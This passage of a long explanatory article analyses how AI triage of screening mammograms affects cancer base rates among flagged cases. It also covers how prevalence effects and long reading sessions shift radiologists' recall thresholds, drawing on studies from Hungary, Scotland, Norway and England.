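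The extended pilot includes the initial pilot's site and months, so the first two columns overlap. The last two columns total 24 additional cancers.

In live use, the arbitrators found cancer in 0.9% of the women the AI flagged, while double reading had found it in 1.5% of all the women screened. The rate among flagged women was lower because the AI flagged only women whom double reading had cleared, and most of the cancers had already been found. Double reading had recalled 1,228 women, 238 of whom had cancer. Among the 14,725 women it cleared, the study recorded only 15 cancers, or about 1 per 1,000. The AI flagged 11 of those 15, so a flagged woman was about nine times as likely to have a recorded cancer as the average cleared woman. This ratio slightly overstates the AI's performance, because nobody took another look at the women it had not flagged.

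The 0.9% is also imprecise because it is based on only 11 cancers, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 1.7%. Cancer may have been slightly more common among the flagged cases than in the unread population, or considerably less common, but it was far below the 17% in the Norwegian example.

Before live use, the service had set the AI to a stricter threshold to suit the arbitrators' workload. That should have raised the share of cancers among the flagged cases, but the share fell from 1.3% to 0.9%. This drop could easily be due to chance. The radiologists may also have missed fewer cancers, leaving fewer for the AI to find. Among women cleared by double reading, there were 2.2 recorded cancers per 1,000 in the extended pilot and 1.0 per 1,000 in live use.

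Reviewers also seem to have had a lower threshold for recall in live use than in the initial pilot. The radiologist in that pilot recalled 1.5% of the flagged women, all of whom had cancer. In live use, arbitrators recalled 4.0%, of whom 23% had cancer. During the pilots, the service had already told the women that their results were normal, which may have made reviewers more reluctant to recall them.

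*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a Scottish study that repeated the design with a later version of Mia and included 10,889 women in the Grampian region. Routine reading found 106 cancers, or 9.7 per 1,000 women. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom routine reading had cleared. Two or three senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, or 8.2 per 1,000 flags. Cancer was again no more common among the flagged women than in the whole population before anyone read the images. The most common reason for dismissing a flag, given in 54% of dismissals, was that the earlier mammogram looked much the same.

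### What a stricter operating point does

Ng and colleagues also worked out what would have happened in live use at a still stricter operating point. The AI had already flagged every case at the looser setting that it would flag at the stricter one, so they knew what the arbitrator had decided in each case and whether the woman had cancer.

| Live use in Hungary | Operating point used | Stricter operating point (simulated) |
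|---|---|---|
| AI flags on cleared women | 1,186 | 457 |
| Women recalled | 48 | 24 |
| Additional cancers found | 11 | 10 |
| Cancers as a share of flags | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Cancers as a share of recalls | 23% | 42% |

The arbitrators would have had 729 fewer cases to review and would have raised 23 fewer false alarms, but one more cancer would have been missed. A cancer rate of 2.2% is close to the 1.9% in Norwegian consensus meetings among cases that only one radiologist had flagged. The simulation assumes that the arbitrators would have made the same decisions with fewer cases and a higher proportion of cancers, which is not certain.

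One lost cancer out of 11 is too few to estimate the rate of loss reliably. In the extended pilot, the same change would have lost 2 of 13 cancers. In Scotland, a stricter setting would have cut the flags from 1,345 to 896 and lost 1 of 11 cancers. Together, the three results come to 4 lost cancers out of 35.

The Norwegian data suggest that reviewers would have to examine more cases to find each additional cancer. The table uses Hovda and colleagues' figures for four operating points, and again excludes the cancers that radiologists found at screening.

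| Share of examinations flagged | Base rate among all flags | Base rate after removing screen-detected cancers | Interval cancers flagged, of 1,812 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 0.7% | 692 |
| 3% | 17% | 1.3% | 344 |
| 2% | 24% | 1.7% | 265 |
| 1% | 39% | 2.3% | 147 |

Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest triples the base rate in the leftover pile but loses nearly four fifths of the interval cancers in it. This loss is much greater than in the Hungarian simulation, partly because the range of settings is wider. The two studies also count different cancers. The Norwegian column includes every interval cancer in a flagged examination, whether or not a person could have recognised it, while the Hungarian figures include only cancers that an arbitrator chose to recall. Cancers with lower AI scores are probably harder for an arbitrator to recognise too. If so, a stricter setting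 loses few of the cancers that arbitrators currently find, but it also removes the chance of finding more of the lower-scoring cancers with better review.

Cancer can be much more common among flagged cases if the AI alerts radiologists earlier in the process. The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) used a "safety net" that alerted a radiologist who was about to pass a highly suspicious case. Only 1.5% of examinations scored high enough for an alert. Radiologists saw the alert in 2,233 examinations, and 204 (9%) of these women had cancer. The rate was high partly because each alert depended on one radiologist's reading instead of two, so the alerts included cancers that the other radiologist might have caught anyway.

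### Cancers that the yield does not count

The Hungarian and Scottish percentages are yields, meaning cancers found per flag. The true base rate is higher if the arbitrators dismissed any women who had cancer. In Hungary, arbitrators dismissed 1,138 flags in live use. If 7 of the women flagged in those cases had cancer, the base rate among flags would have been 1.5%, the same as the detection rate in the whole screened population. Ng and colleagues followed the women for only two to nine months, which is too short for most interval cancers to appear. GEMINI's three-year follow-up is not complete.

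The share of flagged women known to have cancer rises with longer follow-up. In the NHS mammograms, about 4% of the women whom Google's system flagged, but who had no cancer found at that screen, were diagnosed within 39 months, either between screens or at the next one. Many of those cancers would have been difficult or impossible to confirm at the time of the original screen, partly because the AI's marks were often in the wrong place.

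A more sensitive test finds even more cancers. In Sweden, Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, offered magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to women with normal mammograms and AI scores in the top 6.9%. Of the 559 women scanned, 36 (6.4%) had cancer. This rate can't be applied directly to Hungary, because the women were volunteers, the AI tool also took account of their underlying risk and how easily their breast tissue could hide a tumour, and MRI can reveal cancers that no reader could find on a mammogram. But the result shows that when a reviewer finds cancer in 1% of flagged cases, several times as many may have it.

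The Hungarian study covered one institution and one AI product, and employees of the product's developer, Kheiron, co-wrote it. Kheiron staff also co-wrote the Scottish study, but that study's analysts worked in a secure system that the company could not access. The Scottish study found a similar yield, so Kheiron's involvement is less likely to explain the Hungarian result.

### Why the same reviewer can receive a different pile

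The population affects the base rate even if the AI stays the same. With the sensitivity and specificity from the Norwegian example, 10% of all flagged cases would be cancers in a population where 0.4% of women have cancer, and 29% where 1.5% do. Actual services differ by about this much. Double reading found 5.9 cancers per 1,000 women in Norway and 14.9 in live use in Hungary, where the rate may have been higher partly because screening had resumed after the pandemic.

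The number of cancers left for an AI system to find also depends on the radiologists who read first. Across ten Norwegian centres, radiologists sent between 4.6% and 12.7% of cases to consensus. If the extra consensus cases led to extra detections, an AI system added after the radiologists who sent more cases would have fewer missed cancers to find.

AI performance also depends on the X-ray machine. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied one AI threshold to 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three machines. The cancers in this table include interval cancers diagnosed within a year.

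| Machine | Share of women flagged | Cancers among flags | Cancers the AI missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2.4% | 7 of 74 |
| GE | 22.7% | 1.6% | 2 of 21 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 8.0% | 12 of 35 |

Cancer was most common among the Philips flags, but only because the AI gave images from that machine lower scores, which also made it miss a third of the cancers. Separate thresholds for each machine narrowed the gap, with cancers making up 4.3% of the Siemens flags and 5.6% of the Philips flags.

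The mix of flagged cases can change over time in the same way. In Scotland the AI flagged 14.6% of all women, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because of a software update to the X-ray machines. Newer machines probably added to the flags in London too. A final reviewer in such a service could read as well as the year before and still find half as many cancers per 100 flags. To tell whether the reviewer's performance has changed, a service also needs to know who read the cases first, which women and machines they came from, and where the AI's operating point was set.

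## Do reviewers judge differently when cancers are rarer or more common?

The share of cancers in a pile can also change how the reviewer judges each case. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered grey images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and up to 30% when only 1 image in 100 did.

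If one in six cases flagged by AI is cancer, the reviewer might recall women more readily than in ordinary screening. But a reviewer who finds cancer in only one flagged case in a hundred might learn that flags are nearly always false and become less willing to recall women.

### What changes when targets are rare

Psychologists usually explain the effect by saying that when targets are rare, people require more evidence before they call something a target and stop searching sooner when they have found nothing. Kunar and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which most misses at low prevalence happened because people stopped searching before they had looked at the target.

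People seem to tell targets from other things about equally well whether targets are rare or common. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with rare targets (1–30% of images) and one with targets in about half of the images. When targets were rare, the decision threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. The ability to discriminate differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. The threshold moved further when the gap in prevalence was wider. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower than 1.8, but it is unlikely to be near zero.

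Trueblood (2019) found the same pattern when people looked for blast cells, immature cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. A statistical model of the results suggested that novices had become more inclined to give one answer, while the images had come to look more or less suspicious to experts. If that is right, experts may not be able to correct the shift just by deciding to recall more people.

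### When a moving threshold is sensible

A reader who becomes more cautious when cancer is rare is not necessarily making a mistake, because the same ambiguous spot is less likely to be cancer. The bell-curve model from the first section shows how far the threshold should move. Suppose a reader considers one missed cancer as bad as *k* false alarms. If *p* is the base rate and *d* is the distance between the peaks, the best threshold is

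*c* = *d*/2 + (1/*d*) × ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ (*kp*)]

The invented reader in that section had *d* = 2.5 and a threshold of *c* = 1.8, in a population where 0.8% of women had cancer. That threshold is best if a missed cancer is as bad as about 31 false alarms. The table shows what the same reader should do with the two piles from the Norwegian example.

| Pile | Base rate | Best threshold | Cancers recalled | Women without cancer recalled |
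|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women screened | 0.8% | 1.8 | 76% | 4% |
| AI flags left after two people have read | 1.3% | 1.6 | 81% | 5% |
| All AI flags | 17% | 0.5 | 98% | 31% |

A reviewer of all the AI's flags should therefore recall women much more readily than an ordinary reader. A reviewer of the leftover flags should behave almost like an ordinary reader, since cancer is nearly as rare among those cases as in the whole population. The percentages are too optimistic for both groups of flagged cases because the AI has already removed most of the obviously normal mammograms, so the remaining cases are harder to tell apart and *d* would be smaller.

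### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the radiologists' normal work, under fictitious names. This raised the share of cancers in the workload only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where the share of cancers was 50%.

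The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20% of the normal cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but that difference was not statistically significant. At least one laboratory reader found each of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic, and all six readers found 7 of them.

A lower threshold does not fully explain the improvement. In the bell-curve model, a reader who finds 70% of cancers with 20% false positives could find 88% by lowering the threshold, but false positives would then rise to about 42%. In the laboratory they were 27%. The radiologists may also have searched more thoroughly there, although with only 50 cases of each kind, some of the difference could be due to chance.

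The experiment also changed both the setting and the prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues point out that this should have made them less motivated, so it is unlikely to explain why they found more cancers. But laboratory work differs from clinical work in other ways, including interruptions and time pressure. The researchers also could not control who read each inserted case in the clinic, so they compared the whole group of 14 with the six who took part later.

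The setting also affects how well radiologists read. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists reread mammograms from the clinic in a laboratory set with extra cancers. Their overall performance had been better in the clinic, even though cancers were rarer there. This makes it less likely that radiologists simply read better in laboratories, but it is also a reason not to assume that they always do worse when cancer is rare.

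### Why other experiments found no loss of accuracy

David Gur and colleagues had reached a different result in 2003. They showed chest images to 14 readers at five levels of disease prevalence and found no difference between the levels in the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This area is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen case with disease a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen case without it.

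The area under the curve does not depend on the reader's threshold for recall. The invented reader with *d* = 2.5 has an area of 0.96 whether the threshold is low enough to find 7 of 8 cancers or high enough to find only 5. Because the two results measure different things, Gur's readers could rank cases equally well at every level of prevalence even though Evans's radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare. However, the apparent gain in discrimination in Evans's laboratory session does not fit easily with Gur's result.

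*The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007), a later analysis of the 2003 data, found that prevalence did affect the ratings. Readers were more confident that disease was present when it was rarer. Their confidence rose by about the same amount for cases with and without disease, which explains why the ranking of cases was not affected. This shift is the opposite of the usual prevalence effect. With a fixed cutoff on the rating scale, these readers would have missed less disease and raised more false alarms when disease was rare.

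Experts may also guard against missing the rare findings that matter most. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, asked ten radiologists to look for three kinds of lesion in lung scans. The radiologists missed 1.5% of the cancers, which appeared in 2% of images, and 4.3% of the air pockets called bullae, which appeared in 40% and are usually harmless. The task was easy enough for novices, and half of all the images contained some kind of lesion. The study therefore shows that experts can stay alert to one rare, serious target, but it did not test how they perform when almost every image is normal.

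### Searching with computer marks

Kunar and colleagues tested a situation closer to that of a reviewer who receives AI flags. They asked people without medical training to search mammograms for masses that the researchers had added. Some images had a red box that imitated a mark from CAD software. The box could surround the mass, appear elsewhere in an image with a mass, or appear on a normal image.

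In one experiment, 24 participants looked for a single type of cancer they had learned to recognise. In another, participants looked for a range of cancerous and benign masses. The table shows their errors when half of the images had a mass and when only 2% did.

| | One type of cancer, 50% | One type of cancer, 2% | Range of masses, 50% | Range of masses, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers, box in the right place | 0.1% | 5.6% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
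| Missed cancers, box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% | 24.8% | 24.4% |
| Missed cancers, no box | 1.7% | 25.8% | 13.5% | 16.3% |
| False alarms on normal images with a box | 2.8% | 2.8% | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| False alarms on normal images without a box | 0.8% | 2.0% | 27.4% | 32.2% |

The first experiment provides some support for both predictions about flags. When cancer was rare overall, 80 of the 1,250 images with a box contained cancer (6.4%), compared with 20 of the 3,750 without one (0.5%). Participants missed fewer cancers in the images with a box, even when the box was in the wrong place. This fits the idea that a flag makes people look harder at the whole image, although the red box may also have simply attracted attention.

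In the same experiment, frequent false flags may also have led participants to miss more cancers. The box surrounded a cancer in 60 of the 104 images with a box when half of all the images had cancer, but in only 60 of 1,250 when cancer was rare. Participants missed 0.1% of correctly marked cancers in the first case and 5.6% in the second. They may have trusted the boxes less, or the rarity of cancer may have affected them as it did in images without boxes.

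The second experiment did not show this pattern. With boxes available, rarity made no reliable difference to the number of missed masses, and participants wrongly accepted the box on nearly half of the normal images that had one. A third group, who saw no boxes, missed 8.5% of cancers when masses were common and 20% when they were rare. People who are unsure what they are looking for may rely on a computer's marks whether or not the marks are usually right. Radiologists know far more about mammograms than these participants did, so the first experiment may be a better guide to how radiologists judge clear cancers, and the second to how they judge ambiguous ones.

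A flag's influence may depend on how the computer presents it, as well as on how often it is right. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the boxes with a written message beside the mammogram and found that changing the message affected how well people detected cancer.

### Actual prevalence, beliefs and feedback

Reviewers rarely know exactly what share of their cases are cancers. They might respond to what a service tells them about that share, to the cases they have seen, or to feedback on their past decisions.

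Expectations alone can change how long radiologists search. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 radiologists the same 30 chest images with different information about how many were abnormal. When told that abnormalities were more common, the radiologists looked at more places and for longer, but their accuracy did not change. According to *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, which analysed this experiment and a similar one, average time on a normal image rose from 8–10 seconds at the lowest stated prevalence to 17–18 seconds at the highest.

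Expecting more disease can also lead to more false alarms. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists read the same 47 chest X-rays, and the researchers used patients' clinical histories to change how much disease the radiologists expected. When they expected more disease, they reported too much of it. An AI flag could have a similar effect if the reviewer believes that flagged women are likely to have cancer.

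Experience may override what people are told. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* describes an experiment by Lau and Huang, who varied the true prevalence and the stated prevalence separately. Errors followed the true prevalence, although participants may not have believed the instructions. Godwin and colleagues found in another experiment that both expectation and repeated exposure to targets had an effect. Telling reviewers the correct base rate might therefore influence them for a while, but their experience of actual cases could later outweigh it.

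When cancer is rarer, feedback can determine whether people become more or less willing to report it. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) analysed decisions by several hundred people who judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each batch of 80 images contained either 20% or 50% melanomas. With feedback after every image, people were more reluctant to call an image melanoma when melanoma was rarer. Without feedback, they were slightly less reluctant, but that difference could have been chance.

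The effect of a batch with feedback carried over to the next batch, even when participants returned more than two hours later. Wolfe suggests that people learn from the kind of mistake they make most often. When targets are rare, most mistakes are false alarms, so feedback encourages people to say "present" less often. Few of the participants were doctors, and only one was a dermatologist. But *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) found that experts, too, adjusted their thresholds to prevalence only when they received feedback.

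However, Kunar and colleagues found a prevalence effect without giving participants feedback, in an experiment where they had told them how common the cancers would be. Believing that targets are rare may have the same effect as learning it from mistakes.

### When a category grows as examples become rare

People without feedback sometimes widen their idea of what they are looking for when it becomes rarer. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each dot was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people started to call some dots blue that they had previously called purple. The researchers called this prevalence-induced concept change, and found similar changes when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical.

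In screening, the same tendency would make a reviewer recall more borderline cases after a long series of normal ones. This is the opposite of the usual prevalence effect, but both can occur because they arise under different conditions. In later experiments on colours, people became more cautious when they received feedback on each answer and tended to widen the category when they did not. In searches of complex images, removing feedback usually weakens the prevalence effect without reversing it.

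In the Hungarian service's live use of AI, final reviewers who followed the results of their recalls would have learned about false alarms much sooner and more often than about missed cancers. Tests after recall showed that 37 were false alarms, but a missed cancer among the 1,138 dismissed flags could take months or years to be discovered.

That could gradually raise their threshold, as feedback did in the melanoma experiment. But participants in that experiment got immediate feedback on every answer. Caruso and colleagues found larger threshold shifts when people got feedback after each image, but no reliable effect from summaries after a batch. Only one publication had tested such summaries, so it is unclear how a reviewer would respond to results that arrive later and mostly concern recalls.

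### Opposing predictions for AI flags

These findings lead to different predictions for different flagged piles.

| Reviewer's situation | Predicted response | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer is common among the flags | Longer search and more recalls, with fewer missed cancers and more false alarms | Evans and colleagues; the experiments on expectations in chest imaging |
| Nearly every flag is false, and the reviewer learns about each false alarm | A higher threshold for recall and more missed cancers | Wolfe's melanoma experiment; Caruso and colleagues |
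| Nearly every flag is false, and the reviewer learns few results | Little change, or slightly more recalls | Levari's experiments; Lyu and colleagues |

The difference between the piles could be larger because people remember a limited number of cases. Wolfe cites earlier research in which people's thresholds seemed to follow the last two or three dozen images. If 1% of flags are cancer, the last 30 flags have a 74% chance of containing none. If 17% are cancer, that chance is 0.4%, and the last 30 would contain about five on average. A reviewer of leftover flags could therefore go through many periods in which every flag seems false, even if the AI is working as intended.

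Expectations from an earlier job could also matter. A radiologist who moves from ordinary screening to a set of cases of which 17% are cancers may at first recall too few, while one used to examining women with symptoms may recall too many of the leftover flags. The melanoma results suggest that such habits can last beyond one session, but nobody has measured how long they last in people who review AI flags.

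Making cancer seem more common may not solve the problem either. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting extra test images did not improve sensitivity over double screening. The experiment with clinical histories suggests that expecting cancer more often could also lead reviewers to raise more false alarms, which arbitrators are supposed to prevent.

None of these experiments tested arbitrators. Evans and colleagues suggested inserting known cases among the women radiologists examine after a suspicious screen, where cancer is more common, but acknowledged that this would create other problems. A direct test would show arbitrators the same flagged mammograms in sets with different proportions of cancers. It would separately vary what they knew about the base rate and what feedback they got on their decisions. Without such a test, researchers cannot tell whether a final reviewer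 who dismisses an AI flag set the threshold too high, searched too briefly, or judged the case as they would have in any other set.

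## Does accuracy fall during long reading sessions?

People who watch for rare signals often detect fewer of them the longer they watch, an effect known as the vigilance decrement. Psychologists began to study it during the Second World War, when trained British radar operators missed more and more German submarines as their flights went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report whenever its hand jumped two steps instead of one. Detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press).

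Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Similar concerns led to rules on breaks. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, people who X-ray cabin baggage should normally look at images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then stop for at least 10. European breast screening guidelines from 2006 warned that radiologists' performance got worse after 30 to 40 minutes. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues wrote in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* (2021) that this advice rested mainly on expert opinion.

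### How reading differs from watching a clock

A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader makes a decision, whereas the jump of Mackworth's clock hand was over in a moment, so anyone who looked away missed it. Readers also set their own pace and can usually stop when they feel tired.

Research on airport baggage screening suggests that whether accuracy falls depends partly on control over the pace. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month trial at an international airport in which 22 screeners worked for up to an hour without a break. The system sometimes added a fictional threat, such as a weapon, to a real bag's image so the researchers could measure how many threats the screeners found. Detection stayed stable over the session when the flow of bags was light or average, but when the flow was heavy, screeners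 sped up and found fewer threats as the session went on. The paper also cites an earlier airport study in which detection fell from 94% to 87% after 30 minutes, but only when screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute.

Even in laboratory tasks, people may report fewer signals over time without becoming worse at seeing them. Klein and Feltmate describe two papers from 1963 that reached opposite conclusions about this decline. One found that people had become more reluctant to report a signal, and the other that they had become less able to tell it from the background. The dispute continues, partly because someone who stops watching for a while reports no signals and raises no false alarms, which can look like a mixture of greater reluctance and reduced ability.

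### Reversing the second reader's order

Ordinarily in England, both readers went through a batch of mammograms in the same order. If each lost concentration towards the end, both would read the same women's mammograms least accurately. The CO-OPS trial tested having one reader start from the other end, so that any lapses would affect different women.

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports results for 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. Software randomly assigned each batch to one of two groups just before a reader opened it. In the control group, both readers worked forwards or both worked backwards. In the other group, they worked in opposite directions. Readers could see their own direction but not their colleague's, so they did not know which group a batch was in.

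| | Same order | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 597,505 | 596,642 |
| Cancers detected | 5,212 (0.87%) | 5,272 (0.88%) |
| Women recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% |
| Cases on which the readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers had hoped for 0.5 extra cancers detected per 1,000 women, but the trial was large enough to make a benefit of that size unlikely, since the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 0.4. There was also no benefit among the first and last five cases of each batch, where the two readers' concentration should have differed most. There was no benefit either at the 16 centres where the second reader could not see the first reader's opinion, so copying does not explain the result.

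The most likely reason is that detection fell little during a batch, so the new order had little to correct. A first reader was about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case of a batch as in the first. But first readers flagged fewer women for recall as the batch went on, from 6.4% at the first position to 4.6% at the 40th.

Despite this fall, overall recall did not differ between the two groups. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers differ in what they find suspicious, so two readers who start with the same case may flag different women early on.

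### Two hundred mammograms without a break

The median batch contained only 35 cases, and a batch of 40 takes about 20 to 30 minutes to read, so a decline that needed longer to develop might not have appeared. But readers often went straight from one batch to the next, and the software recorded the time of every decision. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used these times to join consecutive batches into longer sessions, counting a gap of at least 20 minutes between decisions as a break.

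The analysis covers 1,069,566 women and 360 readers. It includes cancers that caused symptoms within three years, so it can measure sensitivity as well as the number of cancers found. It uses only first readers' decisions, because second readers could often see an earlier opinion.

| Cases since the last break | Women the first reader would recall | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
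| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Sensitivity did not change significantly over the 200 cases, which a typical reader would take about two hours to read. Readers raised fewer false alarms as the session went on, so their overall accuracy improved. A first reader would recall about 14 fewer women per 1,000 at the end of such a session than at the start. Some of those women would not have come back for tests anyway, because the decision also depended on the second reader and the arbitrators.

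The researchers checked several other explanations for these trends.

- The women at the start of a list might have had more suspicious mammograms. But recall and reading time also fell when readers went through the list backwards.
- Readers who choose long sessions might be quicker and recall fewer women anyway. But the same decline appeared when the researchers looked only at sessions above a given length.
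- Readers might have put difficult cases aside for later. The main analysis left out cases read out of order, and including them did not change the conclusion.

These checks can't show how readers would perform if they were made to continue. A reader who felt tired after 80 cases could stop, so the results for the 200th case come from readers who chose to carry on.

The study found no significant change in cancer detection, and its results rule out a collapse but not a slow decline. The odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five further cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, with a range from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

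### Why this looks like a moving threshold

The English readers raised fewer false alarms and missed few, if any, additional cancers. If tiredness were making them worse at telling cancer from normal tissue, they should have missed more cancers, raised more false alarms, or both. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculated this ability and the readers' decision threshold separately, and found that the ability stayed about the same while the threshold rose.

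Such a shift might affect the invented reader from the first section, with *d* = 2.5, as follows. If the threshold moves from 1.76 to 1.95, false alarms fall from 3.9% to 2.6% of women without cancer, which is close to the change in England. Sensitivity falls from 77% to 71%, so the reader finds about 8% fewer cancers. That drop matches the best estimate from the English data, but the estimate is too uncertain to confirm the model.

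The loss could also be smaller than this. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that if readers begin by recalling women with minimal signs of cancer, raising their threshold somewhat mostly removes false alarms.

The study compares this pattern to the prevalence effect. A reader who has just passed dozens of normal mammograms may need more evidence before recalling a woman and may stop searching sooner. That would explain why both recall and reading time fell, but the study did not test the cause directly.

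Breaks moved readers' threshold for recall back towards its starting point. After at least eight hours away, readers recalled about 5% of women at first and 3.5% by the 200th case. When the researchers also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes, the rate started at 4.7% and fell to 3.2%. A short break seems to undo only part of the change. Frequent breaks would be counterproductive if the only aim were to avoid false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers choose when to stop.

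Breaks may still be worth having for other reasons. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, airport screeners performed equally well over an hour of simulated work with or without breaks, but those who took breaks felt less distress.

### A small loss of cancers in Norway

Backmann and colleagues analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists, covering 610,104 women screened in Norway between 2012 and 2018. They treated a 15-minute gap as the end of a batch. The estimates below are adjusted for time of day, day of the week and differences between radiologists, except for the reading times, which are unadjusted medians.

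| Position in the batch | Cancers flagged per 1,000 readings | False alarms | Sensitivity | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.4% | 88.6% | 35 seconds |
| 60 | 3.9 | 4.9% | 87.7% | 27 seconds |
| 150 | 3.7 | 4.3% | 85.9% | 23 seconds |

The fall in cancers flagged was small, at less than a tenth, but statistically significant. False alarms fell by about a fifth. Backmann and colleagues counted every raised score that turned out not to be cancer as a false alarm, including those a consensus meeting dismissed, so many of these false alarms never led to a recall.

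The Norwegian sensitivities are too high to compare with the English ones because the analysis left out interval cancers. A radiologist's miss counted only if the other radiologist had flagged the cancer. If both became less alert at the same point and missed the same cancer, the analysis would not include that cancer.

Norwegian radiologists also didn't always read cases in their original order. Among cases read singly, 48 per 1,000 were cancers that the radiologist flagged, more than ten times the usual rate. Backmann and colleagues think co-workers had sometimes pointed out suspicious cases, which the radiologist then read first. Their adjusted estimates exclude the first three positions in each batch, but some of the cases co-workers pointed out may have come later. If these were mostly obvious cancers, radiologists would seem better at detecting cancer near the start of a batch even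 if their performance never changed. The English trial could check for such problems because it had randomised the reading order.

There may also be a real difference between the countries. The Norwegian radiologists read faster, and Backmann and colleagues estimated that shorter reading times accounted for 17% of the fall in detected cancers. English readers may have had enough time per case to speed up without missing much. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also suggest that the same shift in threshold leads to more missed cancers in Norway because readers there start from a different threshold. This is harder to assess because the women and the screening intervals also differ.

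However, the two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In the Norwegian study, the rate of detected cancers fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 between the 10th and the 200th case, a drop of about 10%. The English study's best estimate was a fall of about 8% over 200 cases. It might have found a decline as large as the Norwegian one but been unable to distinguish it from chance.

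### What might carry over to a short list of flagged cases

Both studies measured ordinary readers going through long lists of mammograms, almost all of them normal. A final reviewer has fewer and harder cases. In Norway, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, consensus or arbitration took an average of 2 minutes 12 seconds per case, compared with 41 seconds for an ordinary reading. At the slower rate, a reviewer would get through about 27 cases in an hour.

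Radiologists also slow down when an AI system flags a case. In the German "safety net" study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the median reading time was 99 seconds for cases with an alert and 16 seconds for cases the AI had labelled normal. Fatigue from reading many nearly identical images is therefore less of a concern for a final reviewer, though difficult decisions may also be tiring.

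Short lists could instead keep reviewers at the threshold for recall they start with. In live use, the Hungarian service's AI flagged only about 13 women a week for each of the three radiologists who reviewed its flags. If the threshold rises with the number of cases read, someone who stops after 13 cases would hardly leave the early stage, when English readers were most inclined to recall. An English pilot study, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), suggests that the change begins quickly. Its seven readers recalled more women in the first 10 cases after a break than in the next 10.

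A reviewer who stayed at that early threshold would dismiss fewer flags, which might catch a few more cancers and cause more false alarms. But the threshold may rise because readers see one normal mammogram after another, rather than because of the number of cases they read. If so, the mix of flags matters more than the length of the list, and a reviewer whose flags are 99% false may start dismissing more of them even in a short session.

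The reviewer's previous task could also matter. A radiologist who turns to the AI's flagged cases straight after reading 150 ordinary mammograms may still apply the higher recall threshold from that session, since in England even a 20-minute break did not fully reset it. The same radiologist might recall more of those cases first thing in the morning.

Time pressure may also affect accuracy. If an AI system suddenly flags twice as many women, as Google's system did in London before the researchers adjusted it, reviewers may hurry, as the airport screeners did when they faced a heavy flow of bags.

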